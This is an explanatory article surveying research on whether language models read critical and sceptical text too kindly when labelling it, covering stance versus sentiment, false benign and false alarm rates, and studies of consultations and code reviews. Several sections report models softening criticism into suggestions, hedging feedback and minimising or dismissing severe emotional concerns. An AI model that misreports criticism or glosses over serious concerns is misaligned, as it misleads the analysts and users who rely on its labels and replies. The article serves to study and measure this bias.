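# Positive-tone bias in language models and the misreading of critical and sceptical text

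## How language models label text, and what it means to misread criticism

Positive-tone bias is a language model's tendency to write more favourably, or to read text as more favourable, than a reference standard warrants. Language models are the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers also use them to label thousands of tweets, news comments or survey answers. If a model labels complaints as helpful advice, or attacks as neutral remarks, the results show less opposition than the texts contain. Whether models err in this direction is in dispute. Few studies have directly measured how often they label criticism as suggestion, so much of the argument relies on related tasks such as detecting hate speech or political opinion.

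### From text to label

Suppose a city receives 50,000 comments on a transport plan and an analyst wants to know how many are critical. Human coders could read them all, but Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* that manual labelling on that scale is expensive, slow and inconsistent between coders. The analyst could instead use a model annotator, a language model that assigns labels in place of human coders or alongside them.

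The analyst first writes a codebook that defines each category and gives rules for doubtful cases, then turns it into a prompt, the written instructions for the model. The prompt lists the permitted labels, such as "critical", "constructive suggestion", "supportive" and "neutral". A short program then sends the model the prompt with one comment at a time and stores each label the model returns.

What happens inside the model is ordinary text prediction. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, the model computes a probability:

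P(tᵢ | text) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h)

Here h is a list of numbers that the model derives from the prompt and the comment, and wᵢ is a list of learned weights for token i. With the usual settings, the model outputs the most probable label, even if another label is almost as probable. Fang and colleagues warn that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label.

The last step is therefore to check the model's labels against reference labels, which human coders assign to a sample of the same texts. In Fang and colleagues' worked example, a model scored ten student conversations from 0 to 2 for how specific the student's study goal was. It matched the expert score in three cases and gave a higher score in the other seven. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.222. In one written justification, the model credited a goal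 for being measurable and actionable, which is different from being specific. After the researchers revised the prompt, alpha rose to 0.894. The sample was very small, and study goals are very different from criticism. Still, the example illustrates systematic error, because every mistake was in the same direction, whereas random errors would fall in both. It also shows that loose instructions can contribute to such error.

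Reference labels are themselves judgements. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) independently labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same codebooks. Agreement among the three coders, measured by alpha, ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to about zero for emotive rhetoric. On the seven tasks where the coders agreed best, their average alpha was 0.61, and 12 of the 13 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them at between 0.47 and 0.64. A mismatch between model and human may therefore mean that the model is wrong, that the human is wrong, or that the text supports both readings. Alpha also doesn't show the direction of errors, so two annotators can agree with a third equally often even if one of them errs only by reading texts too positively.

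### Sentiment, stance, toxicity and constructiveness

Many apparent misreadings happen when someone asks for one property of a text but wants another. Sentiment is the emotional tone of the wording. Stance is whether the author is for, against or neutral towards a named target. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, had more than 4,000 tweets labelled for both. One tweet, on the legalisation of abortion, reads "The woman has a voice. Who speaks for the baby? I'm just askin." Annotators could infer a stance from it even though it never mentions abortion.

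The same researchers calculated how well stance could be predicted from perfect knowledge of sentiment. Even with the best rule for converting sentiment into stance, the F-score (a measure that penalises both missed cases and false ones) averaged 53 out of 100 over five targets, compared with 40 for always guessing the most common stance. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020), a survey of the field, includes one tweet that opposes legal abortion in positive language and another that opposes it with no detectable sentiment. In *Sentiment is Not Stance*, Bestvater and Monroe also distinguish the overall tone of a political text from its position on a target.

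An instruction to label "sentiment" is ambiguous because the word can mean either emotional tone or opinion. Burnham (2024), in *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, asked GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all now old models, to label the same tweets about politicians for sentiment, emotional tone and stance. The "sentiment" labels mostly tracked emotional tone, and an analyst who used them to measure opinion could expect them to be right at most about two-thirds of the time. When a model labels a calmly worded objection "neutral", it may therefore have judged the tone correctly when the analyst wanted the stance.

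Toxicity covers abuse, insults and demeaning language. For years publishers could get toxicity scores from Perspective, a dedicated service that will stay active only until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Constructiveness is the hardest of the four properties to define. *Constructive Language in News Comments* (Kolhatkar and Taboada, 2017) surveyed internet users and used their answers to define constructive comments as those that aim at civil dialogue, stay relevant to the article, address specific points and offer evidence. Perspective's "constructive" attribute requires specific or well-reasoned points "without disrespect or provocation", according to the definition reproduced in *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024).

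Real comments do not always meet that last condition. Kolhatkar and Taboada's annotators found some degree of toxicity in 17.89% of constructive comments and 21.42% of non-constructive ones. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) reports a correlation of −0.02 between constructiveness and toxicity in a later corpus of 12,000 comments. However, those comments had already gone through automatic moderation and flagging by other commenters, and very toxic ones were rare. A constructive comment also does not have to propose anything, since "provides a solution" was only one of five constructive traits on the paper's list. According to the literature review in *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024), constructive comments are more likely than others to show disagreement.

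So a model that labels a sharp, well-argued objection "constructive" may have made no mistake at all. The mistake worth studying is narrower, and it needs narrower terms:

- A critical statement finds fault with something, whether or not it proposes a remedy.
- A constructive suggestion proposes an improvement and accepts the aim of what it comments on.
- A sceptical statement doubts a claim or plan, often without negative wording.
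- A hostile statement attacks or demeans its target.

### A sceptical question as a test case

A commenter on the transport plan might write, "Has anyone checked whether this scheme works at all?" The commenter evidently doubts the scheme, so the stance is sceptical and probably opposed. But the comment contains no insult and no plainly negative word, so a coder who goes by vocabulary will mark it neutral. Mohammad and colleagues had the same difficulty with rhetorical questions, which a reader can take as plain queries or as signs of frustration. Their questionnaire listed "questioning validity/competence" as an example of negative language, so their annotators would have had grounds to call this comment negative.

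It can also be read as a suggestion that somebody should evaluate the scheme. People readily make that kind of inference. In *Open Domain Suggestion Mining*, Negi, de Rijke and Buitelaar (2018) showed each sentence to 50 lay annotators and asked whether it was a suggestion, without defining the term. One sentence only complained of "a very annoying bug" that hid apps in the Windows 10 store. Just 64% called it a non-suggestion, so about a third saw a suggestion in it. A second round, with instructions to count only explicit suggestions, did not reduce the disagreement.

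Human annotators were also generous in Kolhatkar and Thain's corpus. A professional moderator re-labelled 100 of the comments and disagreed with the crowd on 13, mostly because the crowd had marked comments as constructive and the moderator had not. One of these comments opened with a series of sceptical questions about who issues credentials to journalists. The moderator could see why people had found it constructive, but thought the commenter had either not read the article or not understood it.

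"Constructive suggestion" is the wrong label for the question about the scheme under the definitions above, because the person asking it proposes no improvement and does not accept that the scheme is worth having. The label would be defensible under a vaguer codebook. To show that a model misreads such comments, researchers have to show that it does so more often than careful people given the same instructions.

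### Writing kindly and reading kindly

People often claim both that language models write in a warm, positive manner and that they read critical text too favourably, meaning that they give it milder labels than it deserves. The first claim does not entail the second, because a model's prose and its labels are different outputs, and each needs its own test.

*Two Wrongs, No Right* (Kotte, 2026) gives a reason to distinguish how warmly a model writes from how leniently it labels text. The study tested three small open models tuned to follow instructions as assistants. Two of them, Mistral and Qwen2.5, labelled 60.4% and 53.3% of non-hateful tweets as hate speech. Assistant training therefore does not guarantee lenient labels, but Kotte did not measure how warmly these models write, so the study does not compare the two behaviours directly.

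A model can also miss hostility for reasons unrelated to positive-tone bias, so such errors alone don't establish that bias. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali social media posts, models missed on average 79.9% of the 46 posts that human annotators had marked hateful and 75% of the 35 sarcastic ones, choosing default labels such as "No" instead. They also missed 46.1% of posts with positive or negative sentiment. Trouble with indirect language, or a habit of choosing the default label, would explain these figures at least as well as positive-tone bias would.

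People who suspect a link between warm writing and lenient labelling usually point to post-training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which includes both flattery and abuse. Post-training then turns this text predictor into an assistant, commonly starting with examples of instructions and good answers to them. Developers then collect judgements about which of several answers is better and adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. If the judges like courteous answers, the model is likely to write warmly. The effect on labels is less direct. Post-training changes the numbers used to compute the probability of every token, including label words, so a preference for agreeable language could in principle lead to a preference for agreeable labels, but this has to be tested.

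### Two error rates

To find out which way a model errs, an analyst needs two figures. Kotte defines them for harmful content, and the same formulas work for criticism:

False benign rate = critical comments that receive a milder label ÷ all critical comments

False alarm rate = non-critical comments labelled critical ÷ all non-critical comments

In the invented table below, human coders have found 20 critical comments among 100, and a model has labelled the same 100.

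| Reference label | Model: critical | Model: not critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Not critical | 2 | 78 | 80 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The false benign rate is 12 ÷ 20, or 0.60. The false alarm rate is 2 ÷ 80, or 0.025. Overall accuracy is (8 + 78) ÷ 100, or 86%, but a program that labelled every comment "not critical" would score 80%. Accuracy is high despite the errors on critical comments because four-fifths of the collection is non-critical and most of those comments are labelled correctly.

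Suppose a second model misses 3 of the critical comments and raises 11 false alarms. Like the first, it makes 14 mistakes, so its accuracy is 86%. Its false benign rate is 0.15 and its false alarm rate is about 0.14. The first model misses most of the critical comments, while the second catches most of them and errs at nearly the same rate in both directions. Raw counts would again mislead, because 11 false alarms against 3 misses would make the second model look harsh. The two models would also give very different estimates of prevalence, the share of the collection that is critical.

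Leniency bias is a high false benign rate with a low false alarm rate, and overcorrection is the reverse. Kotte's third model, Zephyr, showed leniency of the kind in the table, with a false benign rate of 0.729 and a false alarm rate of 0.031 on offensive tweets.

The two rates do not show which milder label the 12 lost comments received, and the rival explanations differ on this point. If models read criticism too kindly, many of the 12 should be labelled as constructive suggestions. If models understate all strong opinions, a pattern known as neutrality bias, the 12 should be labelled as neutral, and warm endorsements of the plan should also be labelled as milder than they are. A third possibility is that the error has no fixed direction, so a different model or task could just as easily produce a surplus of false alarms. The fourth is that the instructions or the human labels are at fault,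 in which case a clearer codebook or a second group of coders would make much of the apparent error disappear.

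## How positive the text written by models is

In tests, how positively models write has varied by task. Models often soften criticism when they give feedback. But when two researchers asked models to improve other people's arguments, the English texts became slightly less positive. Most of the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

### Answers to sceptical questions

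For *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly — Until It Doesn't*, Bardol (2025) wrote neutral, positive and negative versions of 52 questions and sent all 156 prompts to the March 2025 version of GPT-4. In one neutral prompt, Bardol asked whether coffee improves concentration. Bardol called the benefit obvious in the positive version, and in the negative version called it dubious and invited the model to agree. The negative prompts in Bardol's examples are sceptical rather than angry.

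GPT-4 answered each prompt once and then rated its own answer as positive, neutral or negative. Bardol drew two conclusions. The first is an "emotional rebound", in which the model meets negative wording with a neutral or positive answer. The second is a "tone floor", meaning that neutral and positive wording almost never produces a negative answer. Converted from percentages to counts, Bardol's main table reads:

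| Wording of the prompt | Positive answers | Neutral answers | Negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 26 | 25 | 1 |
| Neutral | 8 | 38 | 6 |
| Negative | 18 | 28 | 6 |
| Total | 52 | 91 | 13 |

On these figures, negative answers were equally common after negative and neutral wording, at 11.5%, while positive answers were more than twice as common after negative wording, which would be a rebound. However, the third row is probably a mistake. The paper elsewhere gives totals of 44 positive, 91 neutral and 21 negative answers, and its text reports 14 negative answers to negative prompts, not 6. All three totals match if the third row has 14 negative and 10 positive answers. With that correction, negative answers rise from 12% after neutral wording to 27% after negative wording, while positive answers rise only from 15% to 19%. GPT-4 therefore mostly moved in the same direction as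 the user, with little rebound.

The evidence for the tone floor is stronger, since only 7 of the 104 answers to neutral and positive prompts were negative. But Bardol collected no human answers to the same questions. Some of the questions may deserve a "yes", so we can't tell from the count alone whether GPT-4 was more positive than it should have been.

The ratings also measured something closer to stance than to emotional tone, because Bardol asked GPT-4 whether its answer took an affirmative, negative or neutral position on the question. When GPT-4 was asked in three ways whether AI can replace teachers, Bardol classed all three answers as negative, although they described AI as helpful and were friendly in tone.

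Bardol also reports that the effect of wording on GPT-4's answers disappeared on sensitive topics such as justice, drugs and politics. This claim is based on a measure of the distance between sets of answers, where 0 means identical. Answers to positive and negative wordings were 0.53 apart on sensitive topics and 1.43 apart on everyday ones. But the claim is unreliable, because the paper's own percentages for sensitive topics show a large effect. Negative wording led to negative answers 67% of the time, neutral wording 8% of the time and positive wording never.

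### Comfort that does not fit the situation

A warm reply is only too positive if the situation calls for something else. Almajed and ALdayel (2026), in *Incongruent Positivity*, tested this with 745 posts from Reddit forums, each paired with one human reply and one model reply. Posts from forums on grief and stress counted as severe concerns, and posts asking for relationship or general advice counted as mild ones. Two trained annotators looked for three faults in each reply, and a reply could have more than one:

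- A dismissive reply rejects or overlooks the concern, for example by telling an overwhelmed student to stop overthinking.
- A minimising reply plays down the feeling with generic advice, such as telling someone with burnout to drink more water.
- An unrealistic reply offers an idealised solution, such as the promise that self-belief will make everything work out.

Models minimised severe concerns more often than mild ones, whereas people minimised mild concerns more often. For severe concerns, 33.0% of model replies were minimising, compared with 26.8% of human replies, and 15.4% were dismissive, compared with 7.0%. For mild concerns, 19.4% of model replies were minimising, compared with 56.8% of human replies. Unrealistic replies were rare in every group, at about 2% or less.

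The annotators also chose which reply in each pair gave more emotional relief, without knowing which one came from a model. They preferred the model's reply for 65.8% of mild concerns, but for severe concerns they chose the human reply about half the time.

The result for severe concerns is less reliable than the one for mild concerns. Agreement between annotators on the three faults, measured by Cohen's kappa (interpreted the same way as Krippendorff's alpha), averaged 0.88 for mild concerns but only 0.31 for severe ones. The human replies from the grief and stress forums were also the highest-ranked ones, so the models were compared with better-than-average human writing. Some of the published percentages also conflict. The paper describes 56.8% of human replies to mild concerns as minimising and 64.2% as free of any fault, which adds up to more than 100%.

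Almajed and ALdayel then trained two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, on examples of emotional support. Training on strongly emotional replies led to more minimising, which reached 62.1% of Mistral's replies to mild concerns. Training on replies with little emotion produced more replies with none of the faults. These figures are rough, because the automatic classifier that assigned the labels had an F-score of only 0.52 out of 1, but they suggest that adding emotional language to a model's training can make its replies less suited to the reader.

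Of these faults, minimising is the most similar to misreading criticism, because it treats a serious complaint as a minor one. But a model might correctly identify grief and still respond with a stock phrase of comfort.

### Rewriting other people's arguments

A change in tone is easier to isolate when a model rewrites a text than when it converses, because the rewriting task fixes most of the content. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) asked models to improve student essays and short argumentative texts. They thought the models might make the texts more positive, since earlier researchers had reported such a shift in model writing, and they worried that this could turn an argument against something into an argument for it.

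They scored each English text for polarity, a measure of sentiment from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), and calculated the relative change:

shift = (polarity of rewrite − polarity of original) ÷ |polarity of original| × 100

A shift above +20% counted as positive and one below −20% as negative. In the detailed analysis of Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B, a 2024 model, 335 rewrites became more negative, 211 became more positive and 203 stayed within the 20% band. The median shift was −15%. The mean was +629%, but this is misleading because dividing by an original polarity close to zero turns a tiny change into a very large percentage. Average polarity fell slightly, from 0.13 to 0.11.

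Huber and Niklaus could not identify a positivity bias. The English texts, which were mildly positive initially, mostly moved towards neutral, and OLMo and the Phi-3 models behaved similarly. Short German texts were the exception and became much more positive. The researchers measured German sentiment on a different scale, so the difference could come from the language or from the scoring.

These results fit better with a tendency towards neutral wording than with the idea that models make every text more positive. The same is true of reports that summaries become less emotional after preference training. However, polarity measures the tone of the words, so an argument could keep the same score even if its position were reversed or its force weakened.

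### Opinions about AI and the climate

Tone and opinion can also differ when researchers ask models what they think. *Your AI assistant is much more optimistic about the future of AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a paper in the journal *Humanities and Social Sciences Communications*, which found that models such as GPT-4 express more positive attitudes than people do towards AI with human-level abilities. GPT-4 is an old model despite the 2026 date, because academic publishing is slow. *Toward a Benchmark of How AI Values Diverge From Human Values* (2026), an author's account of publishing in the same journal, describes a wait of almost a year and a half between submission and publication.

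*ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) compares newer models with human investors on a survey question about climate change. Among the investors, 49% were very or extremely concerned, 25% were somewhat concerned and 26% had little or no concern. For every model listed, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, the share of responses expressing high concern was 100%, based on 100 responses per model.

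The models' answers were more hopeful than people's about AI and more worried about the climate. A general positive bias would explain the first result but not the second. The models' climate answers were also unanimous where people disagreed, which is a different distortion from positivity. An analyst who used such a model to stand in for the public would miss the sceptics' views, despite the worried tone of its answers.

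### How models voice disagreement

How models express criticism matters more for labelling than how cheerful they are on average, because an annotator has to recognise criticism in whatever form it takes. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) compared the feedback people and models give on someone's work. Each scenario described a performance, such as a presentation, and gave the speaker's true opinion of it on a scale from 0 to 3 hearts. The speaker's goal was to be informative, to make the performer feel good, or both. A further condition specified no goal.

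In the first experiment, people and models chose from eight fixed phrases, such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". The larger models made choices fairly similar to people's, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for GPT-4o, where 1 is a perfect match. The gap was clearest for bad performances. When the goal was purely to inform, people often chose "It was bad", while models sometimes still chose softer phrases.

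In the second experiment, people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B) wrote feedback in their own words. For poor work, the models commonly combined a compliment with a suggestion. The reader has to infer the negative judgement from the suggestion.

Models seem to hedge praise as well as criticism. Linguists class hedging and indirect phrasing as negative politeness, as distinct from positive politeness such as compliments and expressions of interest. People hedged less as the performance got better, but the models kept hedging at the higher ratings. Zhao and Hawkins warn that listeners may take hedged praise as less favourable than the speaker intended.

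Human judges preferred the model's feedback in 66% of comparisons, and the preference was strongest when the goal was to be informative, so soft wording didn't make the feedback seem less useful. But the researchers suspect that some judges ignored the stated goal and picked whichever reply sounded nicer.

Models do not approve of everything. In *What does AI consider praiseworthy?*, Peterson (2024) sent six models statements of what a user intended to do, from supporting a news source to harming animals. The models, chosen in June 2024, included GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Each reply scored +1 for praise or encouragement, 0 for a neutral response and −1 for criticism.

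On everyday moral choices, between 61% and 72% of replies contained praise or criticism. On news sources, the share ranged from 35% for Claude 3 Sonnet to 88% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For the moral choices, Peterson also subtracted each model's score for the opposite action. The resulting scores had rank correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 with human moral ratings, so the models largely approved and disapproved of the same things as people.

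The models' disapproval often sounded mild. One model told a user who planned to harm animals that it could not recommend this, then proposed "a more positive discussion" about compassion. Peterson used GPT-3.5 Turbo to score the replies, and the scoring instructions listed "However, it's important to consider..." as an example of criticism. They also listed replies that leave the decision to the user but say it may be worth reconsidering.

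That rule allows for an assistant objecting to a plan without explicitly criticising it. But it may count too much as criticism, since the same phrase can introduce a useful fact about a plan the assistant doesn't object to.

### From writing advice to reading advice

Peterson's scoring faced a problem similar to the one in dispute. When a user described a harmful plan, models sometimes suggested counselling. An annotator could mistake this for encouragement, although it was meant to discourage the plan, so Peterson added an instruction to score such suggestions as criticism. The instruction shows that the mistake was foreseeable, but not how often a model annotator would make it.

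These observations suggest that a model which phrases its own criticism as advice may also mistake other people's criticism for advice. This remains a hypothesis because none of these studies compared how a model writes criticism with how it labels criticism by others.

There is also a reason to expect the opposite. Suppose a model judged a comment by how often critics and non-critics use advice wording. The probability that a comment with such wording is critical would be:

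P(critical | advice wording) = a × p ÷ [a × p + b × (1 − p)]

Here p is the prevalence of criticism, a is the share of critical comments phrased as advice, and b is the share of other comments phrased that way. Suppose, as an invented example, that p is 0.5 and b is 0.4. If a is 0.2, the probability that a comment phrased as advice is critical is 0.33. If a is 0.8, as it might be for a very polite model, the probability is 0.67. A very polite model that assumed everyone writes as it does would therefore be more likely to read polite advice as criticism.

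The hypothesis holds only if something else connects how models write with how they read, such as a preference for agreeable labels acquired in post-training. If criticism phrased as advice triggers that preference, the hypothesis applies mainly to polite or indirect criticism. It gives less reason to expect errors on a comment that directly calls the transport plan a waste of money.

An experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would write the same objection bluntly ("This scheme doesn't work"), as a question ("Has anyone checked whether this scheme works at all?") and as advice ("It may be worth checking whether this scheme works"). Human coders would confirm that each version expresses doubt about the scheme. The researchers would then measure how often different models label each version as a constructive suggestion, and how often those models phrase their own criticism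 as advice. If the hypothesis is right, models would make the most errors on the advice version, especially the models that write that way themselves. If errors were equally common on the blunt version, or if the wrong label were usually "neutral", something else would have to be the cause.

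## The view that models read criticism too kindly

On the strongest version of this view, model annotators mistake fault-finding for an offer of help. For example, a resident writes that the transport plan's new bus lanes will ruin the high street, and a model labels the comment "constructive suggestion", as though the resident wanted better bus lanes rather than none. This label counts the resident as a contributor who appears to accept the plan's aims, whereas a neutral label would only remove an opponent from the count.

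The effect on the results could be large. Suppose that 20 of every 100 comments are critical and 10 are constructive suggestions, and that a model labels 12 of the critical comments as constructive suggestions. The analyst would then count 8 critical comments and 22 suggestions. Suggestions would appear nearly three times as common as criticism, when they were actually half as common.

There are reasons to expect models to read criticism too kindly. Many complaints imply a request, and about a third of Negi and colleagues' annotators saw a suggestion in a complaint about a software bug. Developers train assistants to be helpful, and a helpful reply to a complaint usually looks for a remedy. People also soften their own criticism. Negative reviews in English tend to contain more positive words than negative ones, often with a "not" in front. Journals and conferences expect peer reviewers to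 criticise in a positive and constructive tone, according to *Understanding and Supporting Peer Review Using AI-reframed Positive Summary* (2025). These are only reasons to suspect the mistake, and supporting the view would require a count of actual misreadings.

### How much direct evidence exists

A direct test would count how often a model labels comments as suggestions when human coders have labelled them critical. Studies of software feedback, course evaluations, survey answers and public consultations come close, but none reports that figure. Kotte's model Zephyr labelled tweets leniently, missing most of the offensive ones, but the test's labels covered offensiveness, not suggestions.

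The closest match is *Classification of Quality Characteristics in Online User Feedback* (2025), which compared ChatGPT's labels with human reference labels. One category, "feature request", is similar to a constructive suggestion. The human labels included 79 feature requests, while the eight combinations of model and prompt produced between 91 and 126, with an average of 110. The human labels also included 153 comments about user-friendliness, compared with an average of 77 in ChatGPT's labels.

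The totals don't show which comments changed category, so they can't establish that ChatGPT turned complaints about awkward software into requests for new features. Comments about user-friendliness can also be praise. ChatGPT assigned too many "stability" labels as well, and that category would probably contain complaints about crashes. The researchers put their full error tables in an online appendix, so someone could check where the extra feature requests came from.

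In one study of course evaluations, ChatGPT turned a complaint into advice. For *Exploring the use of ChatGPT to analyze student course evaluation comments* (2024), four pharmacy instructors and two ChatGPT accounts summarised 470 student comments in June 2023. One instructor summarised a change students wanted as "end class on time". One ChatGPT account expanded this into advice about rearranging the schedule or providing more breaks. But the account was listing changes, so advice was appropriate, and its summary still mentioned the students' "concerns".

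The instructors and ChatGPT agreed least about the courses' weaknesses, with agreement ranging from 0.53 to 0.81, compared with 0.71 to 0.82 for course topics. ChatGPT may have missed some criticism. The instructors may also have been poor judges of it, since they were reading complaints about their own teaching and reported feeling anxious and frustrated.

In *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026), human coders compared their coding of survey answers with GPT-5's. One coder was concerned that GPT-5 over-interpreted short and unclear answers, coded less precisely, and used themes too broad to be useful. Reading an unstated request into a complaint would be over-interpretation, but the coder did not report that GPT-5 had softened any criticism.

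### Public consultations

The best evidence against the view comes from a public consultation in the United States. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four models judge whether each of 1,260 comments supported or opposed a proposed rule about which foods shops must stock if they accept food-aid benefits. The models included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are much newer than most models studied in this field. On 150 hand-labelled comments, the models' accuracy, averaged over five versions of the prompt, was between 92.7% and 95.6%, or about 7 to 11 mistakes each.

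One convenience store worker commented that the agency "should not require a certain number of units" of each product on display. The sentence is worded as advice, but the writer opposes the rule. When asked for the main argument, all four models identified the objection. GPT-5.4 answered "small store burden", Gemini answered "inventory waste", and Llama and Mistral both named the impact on small businesses.

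The high accuracy doesn't settle the question, because the models could choose only "support" or "oppose" and so couldn't label an objection as a suggestion. Accuracy also doesn't show whether most of the mistakes involved opponents of the rule. The models were much worse at identifying people's arguments. Choosing from 17 categories drawn up by experts, they matched the human label between 41% and 70% of the time.

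The British government's own tool, Consult, uses language models to assign themes to consultation responses. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) covers a consultation on reforming disability benefits. In the main phase, reviewers checked 70,738 responses and left the tool's themes unchanged in 73% of cases. The F-score between Consult and a reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. But the reviewers saw Consult's labels before choosing their own, which probably raised the agreement.

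The reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. If the missed themes were mainly critical, that would support the view. The evaluators found no difference in Consult's performance between disabled and non-disabled respondents, but they did not compare opponents of the reform with supporters.

A low count of critical topics from this tool would not necessarily mean that it had misread the responses either. According to *Consult*, a description of the tool by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), it first assesses whether each response agrees or disagrees with the proposal. It later rewords in neutral terms any topics that express agreement or disagreement. Because of this design choice, someone who looked only at the topic counts could miss the opposition.

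### Polite criticism and blunt criticism

*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online*, the 2024 study mentioned earlier, points to a more specific error. The researchers asked a language model and people in India and the United States which comments in online debates were constructive. The model chose comments that balance opposing views more often than people did. It also gave weight to politeness, while people gave weight to logic and facts.

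If other models judge comments this way, they won't read all criticism too kindly. The outcome will depend on how the critic writes:

| Comment | Likely human label | Likely model label |
|---|---|---|
| Polite and well argued | Constructive | Constructive |
| Polite but poorly argued | Not constructive | Constructive |
| Blunt but well argued | Constructive | Not constructive |
| Blunt and poorly argued | Not constructive | Not constructive |

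The model is too kind in the second row and too harsh in the third. If the two kinds of comment are equally common, the errors cancel out in the total. An analyst would then count the right number of constructive comments but misidentify some of the people who wrote them.

For example, one critic of the transport plan might write, "I can see why the council wants fewer cars, but I'm not sure this scheme will help." Another might write, "This won't cut traffic. Your own survey shows that most drivers are only passing through." Both doubt the plan, but only the second offers evidence. A model that gives higher ratings to balanced and courteous text would rate the first comment higher. If the analyst has to code each comment as either "critical" or "constructive", the first critic may not be counted as an opponent, while the second still is, or is even labelled "hostile".

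The study only partly supports this prediction. It measured judgements of constructiveness, and a constructive comment can also be critical.

In *To Labor is Not to Suffer*, Chen, Karimi and colleagues (2025) found that models associate certain words and situations with a positive or negative emotion, and so label some neutral statements positive and others negative. By the same mechanism, words of thanks could make an objection look friendly, and the word "failure" could make a calm report look hostile. Extending the finding to criticism is an inference, because Chen and colleagues studied neutral statements.

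### Criticism in code reviews

Programmers usually review each other's code before a project accepts it, and these reviews contain a lot of criticism. In *Assessing Harmful Comments and Specificity in Code Review Feedback at Scale*, You, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on such reviews. The newest was Claude Sonnet 4.0, which is now well out of date. Two student researchers labelled 800 threads, each containing everything one reviewer had written about one proposed change. Of these, 300 came from discussions that moderators had locked as "too heated" and 500 came from popular open-source projects.

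The labels were positive, neutral and negative. "Negative" meant harmful, and covered personal attacks, harsh language, terseness, vague or judgemental criticism and repeated nitpicking. Ordinary criticism of code counted as neutral. The test therefore measures whether models can distinguish critical statements from hostile ones.

The best overall F-scores were 0.77 on the heated threads and 0.83 on the general ones, but the scores for the negative label alone were much worse. Precision, the share of a model's negative labels that were correct, ranged from 0.25 to 0.52 on the heated threads and from 0.19 to 0.71 on the general ones. On the general threads, six of the eleven models were wrong more often than right when they called a thread harmful.

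For four models, the published figures are detailed enough to calculate both error rates on the 500 general threads, of which the students had labelled 27 harmful:

| Model | Threads called harmful | Correct | Harmful threads missed | False benign rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 31 | 22 | 5 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 29 | 20 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
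| Nova Pro | 48 | 25 | 2 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Mistral Large | 48 | 26 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

All four models labelled more threads harmful than the students did, so their totals were too harsh. But the two Claude models also missed 19% and 26% of the harmful threads, while wrongly flagging only 2% of the harmless ones. Those error rates are lenient, but the totals still came out too high because there were 473 harmless threads and only 27 harmful ones. Missing one more harmful thread would also raise a model's miss rate by almost four percentage points.

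The examples also give this view only mixed support. Eight models failed to label a thread of repeated nitpicks as negative. Nine missed the hostility in a thread where the reviewer called something "a horrible suggestion", but they may have missed it because of the thread's length. The remark was the 18th of 19 comments, and You and colleagues found that models often missed hostility in long threads.

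All eleven models made the opposite mistake with another comment, in which a reviewer thanked a contributor, explained that the submission broke the project's guidelines and closed it. The students labelled the comment neutral, but the models labelled it negative despite its polite opening. A model that read criticism too kindly should not have labelled such civil, reasoned criticism negative.

You et al. replaced the words "positive", "neutral" and "negative" with arbitrary symbols, such as the names of fruits, which could have hidden a positive bias. If post-training makes models prefer agreeable label words, that preference would have had little effect with these labels.

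The researchers then used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to label all 204,333 threads they had collected from open-source projects. After they removed invalid results and threads written by bots, 121,922 remained, of which the model had labelled 1.9% harmful, compared with 5.4% in the hand-labelled sample. The model had labelled too many threads harmful on that sample, so the lower rate in the full set doesn't show that the model was lenient.

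The 1.9% figure also equals the model's false alarm rate on the sample. At that rate, the model would have flagged about as many threads even if none were harmful. The false alarm rate evidently varies, since the same model flagged only 0.6% of threads in data from 45 companies. Neither percentage is a reliable estimate of how common harmful feedback is.

Multitudes, which took part in the research, also built the labels into a product for its customers. Some users were frustrated when they thought the model had wrongly labelled their feedback as harmful, and the company changed the label from "negative" to "needs attention". These complaints confirm that false alarms happened in practice, but they are weak evidence of how common misses were, because people whose harsh comments the model missed had no reason to complain.

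### Replies to problematic content

In *A comparison of human and ChatGPT classification performance*, Green, Shea and colleagues (2026) studied people who objected to other people's posts. They had three older models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, label 560 YouTube and Twitter comments for seven tactics of objection. An "ad hominem" reply attacks the person, while a "content threat" uses accusatory labels to attack what the person posted. "Logical disqualification", to judge by its name, challenges the reasoning.

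The researchers tried four prompts. In the first three, they asked for one tactic per comment, and the third also allowed "No Match". In the fourth, they asked a separate yes-or-no question about each tactic. Depending on the prompt, GPT-4's F-scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.74 for ad hominem replies, from 0.45 to 0.68 for logical disqualification and from 0.14 to 0.41 for content threats.

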